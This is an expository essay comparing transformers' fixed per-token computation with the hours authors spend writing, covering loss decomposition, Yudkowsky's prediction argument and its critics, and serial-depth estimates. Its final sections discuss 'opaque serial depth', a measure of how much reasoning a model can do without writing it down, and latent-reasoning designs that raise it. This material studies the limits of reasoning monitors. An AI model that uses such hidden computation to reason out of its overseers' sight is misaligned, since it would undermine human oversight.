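# Per-token compute limits of transformers compared with the effort authors spend writing

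## How a language model predicts a page that took hours to write

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its developers train it on a very large amount of existing writing, adjusting it to give higher probability to the pieces that actually came next. Almost all current models share a design called the transformer, which runs a fixed number of processing steps for each piece it predicts. The people who wrote the text had no such limit. A sentence in a mathematics paper may report the outcome of a month's work, but the model has to predict each piece of it in the same number of steps as it would the word "the". This mismatch has led researchers to opposite conclusions about how capable a text predictor has to be. Judging between them requires attention to what the model computes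 and what text it has already been given.

### From text to probabilities

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or a long number may take several. Suppose the model has the sentence "Anna multiplied 47 by 86 and got 4,042" as far as "got" and must predict what follows. The text before the predicted token is called the prefix.

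The model first turns each token of the prefix into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per position (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

A layer begins with attention, the operation that moves information between positions. From the vector at position i the layer computes a "query" q_i, and from the vector at each position j a "key" k_j and a "value" v_j. The score

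s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where d is the length of the key, measures how well key j matches query i. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the average of the values under those weights. So the position of "got" can give large weights to "multiplied", "47" and "86", and a small one to "Anna". A small feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so that no position has access to what comes after it.

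After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from first to last.

The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. Scott Alexander's *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026) estimates that leading models have around 100. The model uses all of them to predict "by" after "Anna multiplied 47", and all of them again to predict the product after "got". A standard model can't stop a pass early on an easy token or extend it for a hard one. Uniform passes also suit the hardware, since a server can process many tokens together only if they all go through the same steps. Models that spend different numbers of steps on different tokens therefore needed a new scheduling method, which Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis devised in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped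 Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026).

A transformer runs all its layers for every token, even though its predictions for easy tokens settle before the last layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a trained probe to find which token each layer of four open models would have predicted if it had been the last. In one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the first layer's top guesses but only about a third of the final ones. On average, predictions of punctuation marks and words like "the" settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs.

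Some newer models loosen the limit by sending the vectors through the same block of layers several times. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses such a loop. Alexander reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to *LT2* (2026), a basic looped transformer sends every token through the loop the same number of times, so hard tokens get no more steps than easy ones. Only adaptive versions vary the number.

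### Arithmetic, depth and elapsed time

Comparisons between a writer's hours and a model's fraction of a second tend to confuse three quantities. Total arithmetic is the number of individual operations. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), this is roughly 2N operations per token. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however much work runs in parallel. Elapsed time is how long the work takes from start to finish.

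Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. One person with a calculator does them one after another. A group of 512 people can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. The group still does 1,023 additions, but in a chain of 10 dependent steps instead of 1,023. How long either method takes depends on how fast people add.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build on this idea by defining a function's depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes it. With one processor per operation, the time needed is proportional to that length. In one pass, a transformer does a lot of parallel work but rather little serial work. This hardly matters for sums, which shallow circuits can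 compute, but other problems probably need more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, such as planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance.

The three quantities can move separately. A faster chip shortens the elapsed time and leaves the other two alone. A wider model, with longer vectors, does much more arithmetic at almost the same depth. A longer prefix gives the model more positions to draw on, but, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) puts the limit, information in a pass through L layers travels at most L steps. (Strictly, each doubling of the prefix adds one step to the sums inside attention, which is very little.)

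Usually only the time an author spent on a page is known, and it is a poor guide to the kind of work the author did. An hour on a page includes typing, choosing between two equally good words, looking up a date, and working through thoughts that each depend on the one before. A shallow forward pass is most likely to fail when predicting the result of a long chain of these dependent thoughts. The other activities may take the author just as long without requiring any depth from the model.

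### What the training loss measures

For each token, the training loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits, and a probability near 1 gives almost 0. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The loss does not depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that predicting tokens is the task that shaped the model, which leaves open what the model computes internally.

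Throughout this training, the prefix is the author's real text. If the model puts most of its probability on the wrong suspect after "The murderer was", its next prediction is still based on text that names the right one. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes it as the implicit standard for transformers. It is also efficient because the whole text is available from the start, so the model can make its predictions for every position in one parallel pass.

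Because a language model predicts each token from the text before it, it can use much of the work the author has already done. Someone who spent an hour finding the right approach to a proof may state that approach in the first line. From the second line on, the model can read the approach in the text and doesn't have to find it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a small task that isolates the effect. Several paths lead outward from a starting point, and one of them ends at a goal. The model gets the start, the goal and a list of all the links between points, and must write out the points along the right path in order. To choose the first point after the start, it has to work out which path reaches the goal, most simply by tracing back from the goal. Every later point is easy in training because the previous correct point is in the prefix, so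 the model can find the link that begins there and copy its other end. The transformers in the experiment learned this copying rule but never learned to choose the first point, even on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the copying rule removes the training signal that would otherwise have taught the model to plan. They call the rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its trainer.

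The task is artificial, and training models to predict several future tokens at once overcame the failure in some settings. But difficulty is also uneven across tokens when models recall ordinary facts. When Gupta and colleagues had models complete statements such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the first token of the answer needed more layers than the second and third. Once the model has "New", "York City" is easy to predict. An author's effort may likewise be concentrated in a few tokens that make the rest easy to predict.

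### Which part of the loss more thought could remove

In the sentence about Anna, the first token is her name. Suppose that one in 256 texts of this kind begins with "Anna". A predictor that assigns the name this probability has a loss of 8 bits on it. More computation would not reduce that loss, because the author could as well have written "Peter" and nothing before the name indicates which it will be. The same goes for the choice of 47 and 86.

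However, the prefix determines the number after "got" if Anna multiplied correctly. A model that can tell only that the product is near 4,000, and spreads its probability evenly over 64 candidates, has a loss of 6 bits on that number. More computation could remove this loss, since a model that carries out the multiplication has a loss close to zero. But a model that had never learned what "multiplied" means might also have a loss of 6 bits, and you couldn't distinguish the two cases from the loss alone.

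Averaged over all texts, the split is exact. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

L = H(Y | X) + E_X [ KL( P(Y | X) ‖ Q(Y | X) ) ],

where X is the prefix, Y the next token, P the true probabilities and Q the model's. The first term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty left to a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The second averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits that the model pays for using Q where P is correct, and it is zero only if the two agree.

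Measuring the terms separately is much harder, because nobody has access to P. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that on web text this bound keeps falling as the prefix grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. As the prefix grows, a larger share of tokens also becomes almost perfectly predictable. Some choices that look free in an isolated sentence were therefore determined by text pages earlier.

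*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the floor to be about 0.593 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base, the best model measured. If that estimate is right, only about 7% of that model's loss can still be removed. But I would not infer much about hard thinking from that figure.

Researchers estimate the floor on loss by extending a curve through the losses of existing models, all of which have limited computation per token. If none of these models can compute a product in one pass, the estimated floor may include the loss from failing to predict it, even though the preceding text determines the answer. Tokens that report the result of long thought are also rare, so a model could get much better at predicting them while its average loss barely changed.

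Finzi and colleagues formalize how the amount of noise in a text depends partly on how much the predictor can compute. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret seed of k random bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string contains only k bits of real uncertainty. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the string has almost n bits of uncertainty and almost no learnable pattern for any predictor whose running time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the seed.

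### Written steps, stored work and cheap rules

Besides adding layers, a model can reduce the shortfall with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes before its answer and can then read back. For Anna's product it might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two. Each written token starts a new forward pass, whose lowest layers can use what the highest layers of the previous pass produced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. Serial depth can therefore grow with the length of the written text. Working that an author shows on the page gives the model similar help during training, but if the author left it in a notebook, the model has to predict the result without it.

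Amortisation means doing a lot of computation during training so that each later answer needs little. A child who has learned the multiplication table, for example, no longer has to count. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, by the approximation Finzi and colleagues use, which is as much arithmetic as 3D single-token predictions. The fixed number of layers therefore limits the computation done for each prediction, not the computation that went into the parameters. But the earlier computation helps only when a new case has enough in common with the training examples.

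A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and gives the right answer on common inputs without using the general method. For example, the product of 47 and 86 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42, and it should be near 4,000 because 50 × 80 is 4,000. Together, these two rules exclude most candidates and save most of the bits without requiring the full multiplication. The copying rule in Bachmann and Nagarajan's task is also a heuristic. It works perfectly when the true prefix is present, but it doesn't help with the first choice.

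A model could achieve a low loss on a page that took hours to write by using the author's own words in the prefix, work stored during training, rules that take little compute, a real recomputation of what the author worked out, or any mixture of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compared the hours people spend on a text with the couple of hundred serial steps in which a model has to predict each token of it. Does that gap in effort mean that the predictor must be more capable than the author, or that it will fall short?

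## Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text is harder than writing it, and the replies

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on 8 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He was answering a popular argument: language models only learn to imitate human text, so they can't end up smarter than the people who wrote it. His reply is a series of examples in which writing a line takes less ability than predicting it. (He uses "GPT", OpenAI's name for its models, for language models in general.)

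### Lines that are easy to write and hard to predict

Yudkowsky supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write a line by choosing 421 and 769 and multiplying them to get 323,749. A model predicting the line from left to right is given 323,749 first and must then find 421. It could try every candidate for primes this small, but RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT won't do it either. Still, a model that could factor such products would have a lower loss on the list than one that couldn't, even though the person who made the list only had to multiply.

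Another example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. Computing the hash is quick, but recovering the original text, the plaintext, from a good hash requires guessing and checking, which is impractical unless the plaintext is common. So a list of hashes followed by their plaintexts is easy to write but nearly impossible to predict.

Other text is hard to predict because it reports events in the world. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the researchers found by running an experiment, and a news story may report something nobody could have foreseen. Human errors are also hard to predict. A person needs no skill to make a mistake, but predicting that particular mistake requires detailed knowledge of the person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can foresee your mistakes and perform them on stage without being as error-prone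 as you are.

Yudkowsky then argues that people spent hours or days crafting much of the internet's text, while GPT-4 has to predict it in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and adds that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking the way people do.

### The order of the line

The factoring example is hard only because the product comes before the primes. Suppose the author picks two different three-digit primes at random and always writes the smaller one first. There are 143 three-digit primes, which form 10,153 possible pairs, so the choice contains log₂(10,153), or about 13.3 bits, of information.

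On the line "421, 769, 323749", the best possible predictor loses 13.3 bits on average on the primes and nothing on the product, which it gets by multiplying. If the product comes first, as in "323749, 421, 769", it loses the 13.3 bits on the product and nothing on the primes, because only one pair of primes multiplies to 323,749. The unavoidable loss is the same in both orders, but achieving it in the second requires factoring. A model that can't factor, but can use simple rules such as checking last digits to narrow the smaller prime down to 16 equally likely candidates, loses 4 extra bits on that prime. Once 421 is in the prefix, the model can find 769 by division.

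The author avoids the difficulty by working in a different order from the reader. Yudkowsky makes a related contrast with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A network that only has to produce a realistic line can choose the plaintext first and then compute the hash. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the analogy in a comment on the essay, writing that a network that has to continue a given text faces an even harder task than prediction. The hash list supports this, because if the judge can compute hashes, a network given the hash has to find a plaintext that matches it.

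Tom Shlomi, another commenter, pointed out that ordinary texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. For example, if a website names the winner of each chess game above the list of moves, a good enough predictor that sees White named as the winner would continue with winning moves for White. Texts that list the outputs of logic circuits before the inputs would be even harder to predict, and a perfect predictor of them could solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Shlomi did not expect a real model to do this, and attributed that to architectures and training methods rather than the loss function.

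The same thing happens on a smaller scale in a research paper. Its abstract states the conclusion before the argument, so the model has to predict the conclusion without having read the reasons.

### The hours behind the text

The person who made the list of products did hardly any work, whereas someone who spent a day writing a paragraph did the thinking behind it. A predictor with a day to spend on that paragraph could in principle think it through too. The prediction is hard because little computation is available for it. If a teacher cuts an exam from three hours to one minute, the exam becomes much harder, and the teacher should also expect lower marks.

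Yudkowsky draws only the first of these conclusions. So does a comment under an earlier LessWrong post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which lists the small, fixed computation per token among reasons models might develop abilities beyond those in their training text. Presumably, the reasoning is that a model which matches the result of long thinking in one short pass must have found a more efficient method than the author's. But training may instead settle on a rule that needs little computation and gets some of the words right. The number of layers gives no reason to expect the more efficient method and, if anything, favours the rule.

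The essay also compares the time an author spends on a whole text with the steps a model takes for a single token. A model makes a pass for every token in the prefix. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, notes that training adjusts the computation on all those tokens together, so the model can begin some of the work behind a difficult word before reaching it.

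*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example that removes most of this help. A student interviews a physics professor, who thinks in silence before answering a question. The transcript includes the answer but none of the thinking. How hard the first words are to predict depends on what the professor did during the pause. The model may have stored the answer in training if the professor was recalling a standard result, but if the professor was working through a new calculation in which each step used the one before, the model would have to do equivalent work in its available forward passes, or guess.

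### Kulveit's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay the next day. He agreed that prediction isn't capped at human level, but thought that parts of the reasoning were wrong. He argued that we can infer very little about what a system will do from knowing what would lower its loss. Lottery players, for example, have every incentive to predict the winning numbers, but that doesn't make them able to. Brains and language models both have limited resources, and he thought the useful question was how they allocate them.

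On this view, predicting a person's errors would often be wasteful. Some errors are systematic, and the simplest way for a model to predict them may be to reproduce the process that causes them, which would make the model more like the person than Yudkowsky suggests. Other errors are random and therefore practically impossible to foresee.

Kulveit was also unconvinced by what Yudkowsky called perhaps his simplest example. In it, someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo", and a powerful mind, which may have read the speaker's entire social media history, gives "mongo" a probability of 20% before hearing it. Kulveit answered that a bounded mind, however smart, would probably spend little effort on a string of random words. If nothing the mind has read distinguishes "mongo" from thousands of other nonsense words, the missing bits are entropy, like the choice of Anna's name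 in the earlier example.

The other disagreement was about whether "harder than being an actual human" means anything. Kulveit noted that part of what human brains do is minimise errors in predicting their sensory input. Scott Alexander develops the comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he calls this theory of the brain a close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. Perfectly predicting everything that reaches the eyes would be as unlimited a task as perfectly predicting the internet. At realistic levels of performance, it is difficult to say which task is harder. A human could not predict text as well as GPT-4, which would itself have failed at living a human life.

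"Human level" is also a poor yardstick because a model can be far better than people at remembering facts and predicting the next token, but worse at working something out. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between the LessWrong users dxu and habryka, habryka was asked whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output successfully mirrored human output. habryka predicted many vastly superhuman abilities, including memory for facts and next-token prediction.

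Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task, so the fact that humans wrote the text does not limit what a model could learn from it. He agreed that it would be false to call the task harder in principle than the ones humans evolved to solve. Kulveit accepted that human authorship sets no such limit but still doubted Yudkowsky's argument for it.

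This leaves the essay with a modest conclusion, and one reviewer later complained that Yudkowsky claims more in the title and last line. The reviewer wrote that training a model on a prediction task doesn't establish that the trained model is a predictor and not an imitator. A reader who defended the essay took it to be about the direction of training, meaning that further gains in ability would still lower the loss of a model about as capable as a human.

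### No ceiling, and no guarantee

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives a simpler argument for the narrow point that human authorship of the training text doesn't rule out superhuman ability. If the text includes many games played by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, a model that played superhuman chess would predict the moves better than one that didn't, even if a person typed them onto the internet. The post adds that the architecture may be incapable of playing at that level.

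*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), from the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical version of the argument, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand, recording only what happens. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever. A model that has to predict the fever can start from the rule that coughs and fevers tend to go together, but to keep getting more accurate it would eventually need something like a theory of the disease.

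This is a good argument against a ceiling, and it holds even if the model does little in each pass. The model could work out the theory gradually over thousands of case histories and store it in its parameters, and applying it to one patient might then take few steps. But the model can't learn the professor's new calculation this way, because it has no earlier copy to learn from. So a model may be better than the people who wrote its training text at finding patterns across many texts, and still be unable to reproduce a long calculation that one of them did.

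The newsletter also says that, as accuracy improves, the network at some point ends up with a model of the world. Here the argument moves from what would lower the loss to what training will find. One can write the gap between the two as

L − H = (B − H) + (L − B),

where H is the entropy, the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities; B is the lowest loss that any setting of the model's parameters could reach; and L is the loss after training. The first bracket is the price of the model's limited size and depth, and the second is the price of imperfect training.

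Yudkowsky's examples show that H, the entropy of text, is lower than the loss of any human-level predictor. A single kind of text is enough to show this, provided that the prefix determines the next token and no human could work it out. GPT-4's inability to factor large numbers doesn't refute the argument, because the examples are about H, not the loss a particular model achieves.

One commenter on LessWrong accepted all of this but didn't see the relevance. The commenter agreed that a perfect predictor would have to be very smart, but saw no reason to think that the architectures in use could get that good with realistic sizes and amounts of data. In the terms above, B may be far above H. Another user replied that Yudkowsky was only rebutting claims of impossibility, and that nobody knew which abilities were within reach. Mathematicians can settle parts of this dispute by proving that a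 fixed number of layers can't compute some function, or by finding parameters that do compute it.

Even if good parameters exist, training still has to find them. Christiano, again in a comment on the essay, illustrated the problem with a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a system can win a third of its games by guessing, so winning that often shows no unusual ability. Only breaking the encryption improves on guessing, so training has no small improvements to build on.

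Partial knowledge is usually more helpful for predicting prose that took hours to write. A model can improve its predictions by learning the field's vocabulary, then the author's habits, then which step tends to follow which in an argument. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss, as the essay's defender said, but many of these improvements come from simple rules, and a model may learn a great many of them before it does anything like the author's thinking.

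The path-finding task of Bachmann and Nagarajan shows that the second bracket can be large. In the settings where training the model to predict several tokens at once fixed its failure to choose the first step, the model evidently had enough layers, but ordinary next-token training had not made use of them. Finding out how common this is requires measuring models on the particular tokens that took the author effort. The problems need to be new, because a model may have stored the answers to old ones.

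### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that it would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a human would say, or in the predicted words themselves. The loss function doesn't determine which.

His example is a news story whose outcome is still unknown. One can ask the model for the outcome directly, or have it predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from having learned to copy useful human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do for people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. The direct method can draw on tacit knowledge about news stories that people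 lack, but he expected copied human reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable tasks.

The limit on computation complicates the test, because a model that writes a page of reasoning before its forecast has run hundreds of passes, each able to use the text from earlier ones. Its advantage could come from the human method, from the additional serial steps, or from both. Christiano mentions the extra computation only as a tiny benefit that copying would still have for a nearly perfect predictor, but the benefit may be large for models well short of perfection. Cleo Nardo, whom another commenter quoted in the same discussion, uses the name "Static GPT" for the single forward pass, which can compute only a limited range of functions. "Dynamic GPT" is the system that runs this pass repeatedly on its own output, and it can in practice carry out almost any computation.

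McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, explains that after learning to predict existing text, current models are trained further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a program evaluates the outcomes, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. The model's written steps now only have to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would have written them, so a model trained this way may reason usefully without predicting what a human would write.

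It also means that a current model's success is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's original question. AGI Friday reports that an old Facebook model, asked how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut, answered three, while a modern model answers correctly. The improvement may come from better prediction of human text, from reinforcement learning, or from steps written before the answer. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question academic in 2024 because developers no longer trained models on human text alone. That change in training did not remove the limit on each pass. LessWrong users still discuss the question, and a post of 19 May 2026, *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, links to the essay.

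## The computation behind one page, counted for the author and for the model

Suppose a physicist spends three hours on a 400-word page that explains the result of a new calculation. The page has about 2,400 characters, at six per word including the space, and about 530 tokens, at four for every three words. This section compares how much computation the physicist put into the page with how much a model has for predicting it.

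### What fills the three hours

Typing takes up very little of the time. In *The KLiCKe Corpus*, Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) logged the keystrokes of 4,992 adults in the United States as each wrote an argumentative essay. In a separate test, the same people repeatedly copied a short sentence of common words, averaging 531 characters a minute. At that speed, typing the physicist's page would take four and a half minutes. When writing their essays, they averaged 3,365 keystrokes in 26.4 minutes, or about 127 a minute, which is about a quarter of their copying speed.

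Half-hour essays are a poor guide to slow writing, though. The participants had to work without reference materials, and the website warned them if they stopped for more than two minutes. Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ScholaWrite*, instead logged ten graduate students who were writing five computer science papers over four months. The students added 118,960 words in total and deleted 62,679. At that ratio, a page that ends up with 400 words takes about 850 words of typing and 450 words of deleting. (The ratio is approximate, partly because in four of the five projects only one of the three or four authors took part.)

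If the physicist deletes one character at a time, this comes to about 7,700 keystrokes, which would take 15 minutes at the copying speed and an hour at the essay writers' pace. That leaves two hours that typing and ordinary pauses don't explain. Keystroke logs contain little information about such time. Le and colleagues recorded only what the students did in their online editor, so the data leave out planning in other programs and thinking away from the computer.

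Even the pauses in a log are hard to interpret. Medimorec and Risko note in *Pauses in written composition* (2017) that researchers often treat them as a sign of higher-level thinking. But when Tian and colleagues analysed 400 of their essays, the better ones tended to have shorter pauses. Fluent writers may need less time for the same thought.

Much of the effort recorded in the logs is work that a predictor need not repeat. An author who spends ten minutes replacing an awkward phrase with the usual one, for example, has made the page easier to predict. Le and colleagues labelled each edit by the writer's apparent purpose. Adding new text accounted for 57.4% of the edits, improving clarity for 11.5%, generating ideas for 7%, organising them for 0.5%, and correcting numbers, equations or other evidence for 0.7%. The students organised ideas in fewer but longer stretches, so counting edits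 probably understates that work.

### Total arithmetic

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. One example task is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, giving the most weight to one that estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. This method suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second is enough. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

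Three hours are 10,800 seconds. The physicist's total is therefore about 10¹⁹ operations at the middle estimate, with a range from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 27 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, it needs 54 billion operations for each token and about 3 × 10¹³ for the page's 530 tokens. This count leaves out the comparisons between positions inside attention, which add little on a text this short. A much larger model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need about 10¹⁵ operations for the page.

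At Carlsmith's middle estimate, the physicist's page takes nearly 400,000 times as much arithmetic as Gemma 3 27B's and 10,000 times as much as the larger model's. Across his whole range, the ratio for the larger model could be from 100 to a million.

These ratios do not show that the model has too little arithmetic for the page. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to replace a brain, not how much a brain performs, and warns that no single number is "equivalent" to the brain. The most efficient way to do a task may be very different from the brain's. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations these estimates assign to a person doing the same multiplication.

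### Steps that must happen in order

When a neuron's voltage crosses a threshold, a spike travels along its output fibre and releases chemicals that change the voltage of the next neuron. If we assume that one such step takes ten milliseconds, 100 steps can follow one another each second, though any rate from 10 to 1,000 seems reasonable. Over three hours, the physicist's brain could then go through about a million steps in a row, or between 100,000 and 10 million across that range of rates.

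Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. When it predicts an existing page, it processes all 530 positions in parallel, so the whole page takes no more successive layers than a single token does. If the model were writing the page, each token would depend on the one before, so the page would take 530 × 62, or about 33,000, successive layers.

A million neural steps and 62 layers are counts in different units. A layer contains many operations that depend on each other, and a neuron's response to its inputs presumably does too. Designers also choose what to call a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem, at least for machines, by counting basic operations.

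### Opaque serial depth

Their circuits use two kinds of operation. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. As before, depth is the longest chain of these operations in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. The size limit matters because a fairly shallow circuit could otherwise store the answer to every possible input, though it would be impossibly large.

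Brown-Cohen and colleagues then mark the points in a computation that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between these points. For a transformer, it is the depth of one forward pass, however many tokens the model writes, because every pass starts from tokens and ends in one. The measure is meant to show how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. It suits prediction just as well, because a model predicting existing text has only one forward pass between reading the prefix and giving its probabilities.

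The paper works through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. The depth is 2.
- Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1). The depth is 4.
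- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is 3.

The network performs 47 operations, and its total depth is 9, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, it would perform about two million operations, but its depth would rise only to 25, because adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds instead of two.

For Gemma 3 27B, the same accounting gives

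depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. In 52 of the 62 layers, attention covers only nearby tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 185. In the other ten, attention covers the whole text. Each has a depth of 165 + 2 log₂ T, because two of its sums run over all T tokens. The operations before the first layer and after the last add another 52. For the physicist's page, the total is about 11,500. At the longest text the model accepts, about 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17 and the total is 11,662. A text 240 times as long therefore adds little more than 1% to the depth.

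These numbers are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real model is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure one circuit that does the job, and a shallower one may exist. Their own software, which misses some shortcuts, gave 14,856 for the same model. In a follow-up, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research lowered the bound for the smaller Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 without changing the model at all. It counted any operation on two 32-bit values as one step, packed two 16-bit numbers into each value, and ran some operations alongside others. Its rule of thumb for standard transformers,

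layers × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where D is the length of the vectors and the brackets mean rounding up, gives about 4,900 for the 27B model on the physicist's page. That is less than half the first bound.

A model can have high depth without being able to do much with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores unusually high on depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines, which add 12,200 steps in total. But each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so Redwood Research regards the high score as a flaw in its definition of depth.

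| | Physicist, three hours | Gemma 3 27B, predicting the page |
|---|---|---|
| Total arithmetic | about 10¹⁹ operations (10¹⁷ to 10²¹) | about 3 × 10¹³ operations |
| Successive steps | about 1 million neural steps (100,000 to 10 million) | 62 layers, or at most about 11,500 basic operations |

The totals are roughly comparable, though the physicist's is an estimate of the computation needed to replace a brain. The serial figures are much less comparable. The physicist's million neural steps are about 17,000 times the model's 62 layers, but only about 90 times its 11,500 serial basic operations. Neurons also do more than one basic operation per step. If a neuron added up a thousand inputs, that would take ten rounds of paired addition and raise the second ratio to about 900. The physicist probably has the longer chain of steps available on any of these counts, but nobody can say by how much.

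### Designs that lift the limit

The limit on depth comes from the transformer rather than the task of predicting text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this by working out how depth grows in other designs. In a transformer with L layers, depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so the length of the text hardly affects it.

A recurrent network passes an updated vector from each token to the next. A path through it can go up through the layers or along the text, so the depth grows as (L + T) log D. With 62 layers and 530 tokens, a path can have 592 moves instead of 62, and with 128,000 tokens, more than 128,000. Developers can train such a network on the same text with the same loss. On the physicist's page, it could in principle carry one long calculation from the first word to the last.

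Some networks that pass a state along the text gain less. Mamba, one such network, usually runs one token at a time, but another method computes the same result mostly in parallel. Redwood Research therefore counts it as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

Latent reasoning adds depth without lengthening the text. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model ends a reasoning step by feeding its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If people can't read these vectors, the depth grows as L × S × (log T + log D), where S is the number of latent steps. A thousand of them would raise the bound for a model like Gemma 3 27B from 11,500 to 11.5 million. That is a larger number than the middle estimate for the physicist, though the two are in different units. Looping is a milder change. Running the whole stack of layers k times multiplies the depth by k, but 60 layers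 run twice are no deeper than 120 layers run once.

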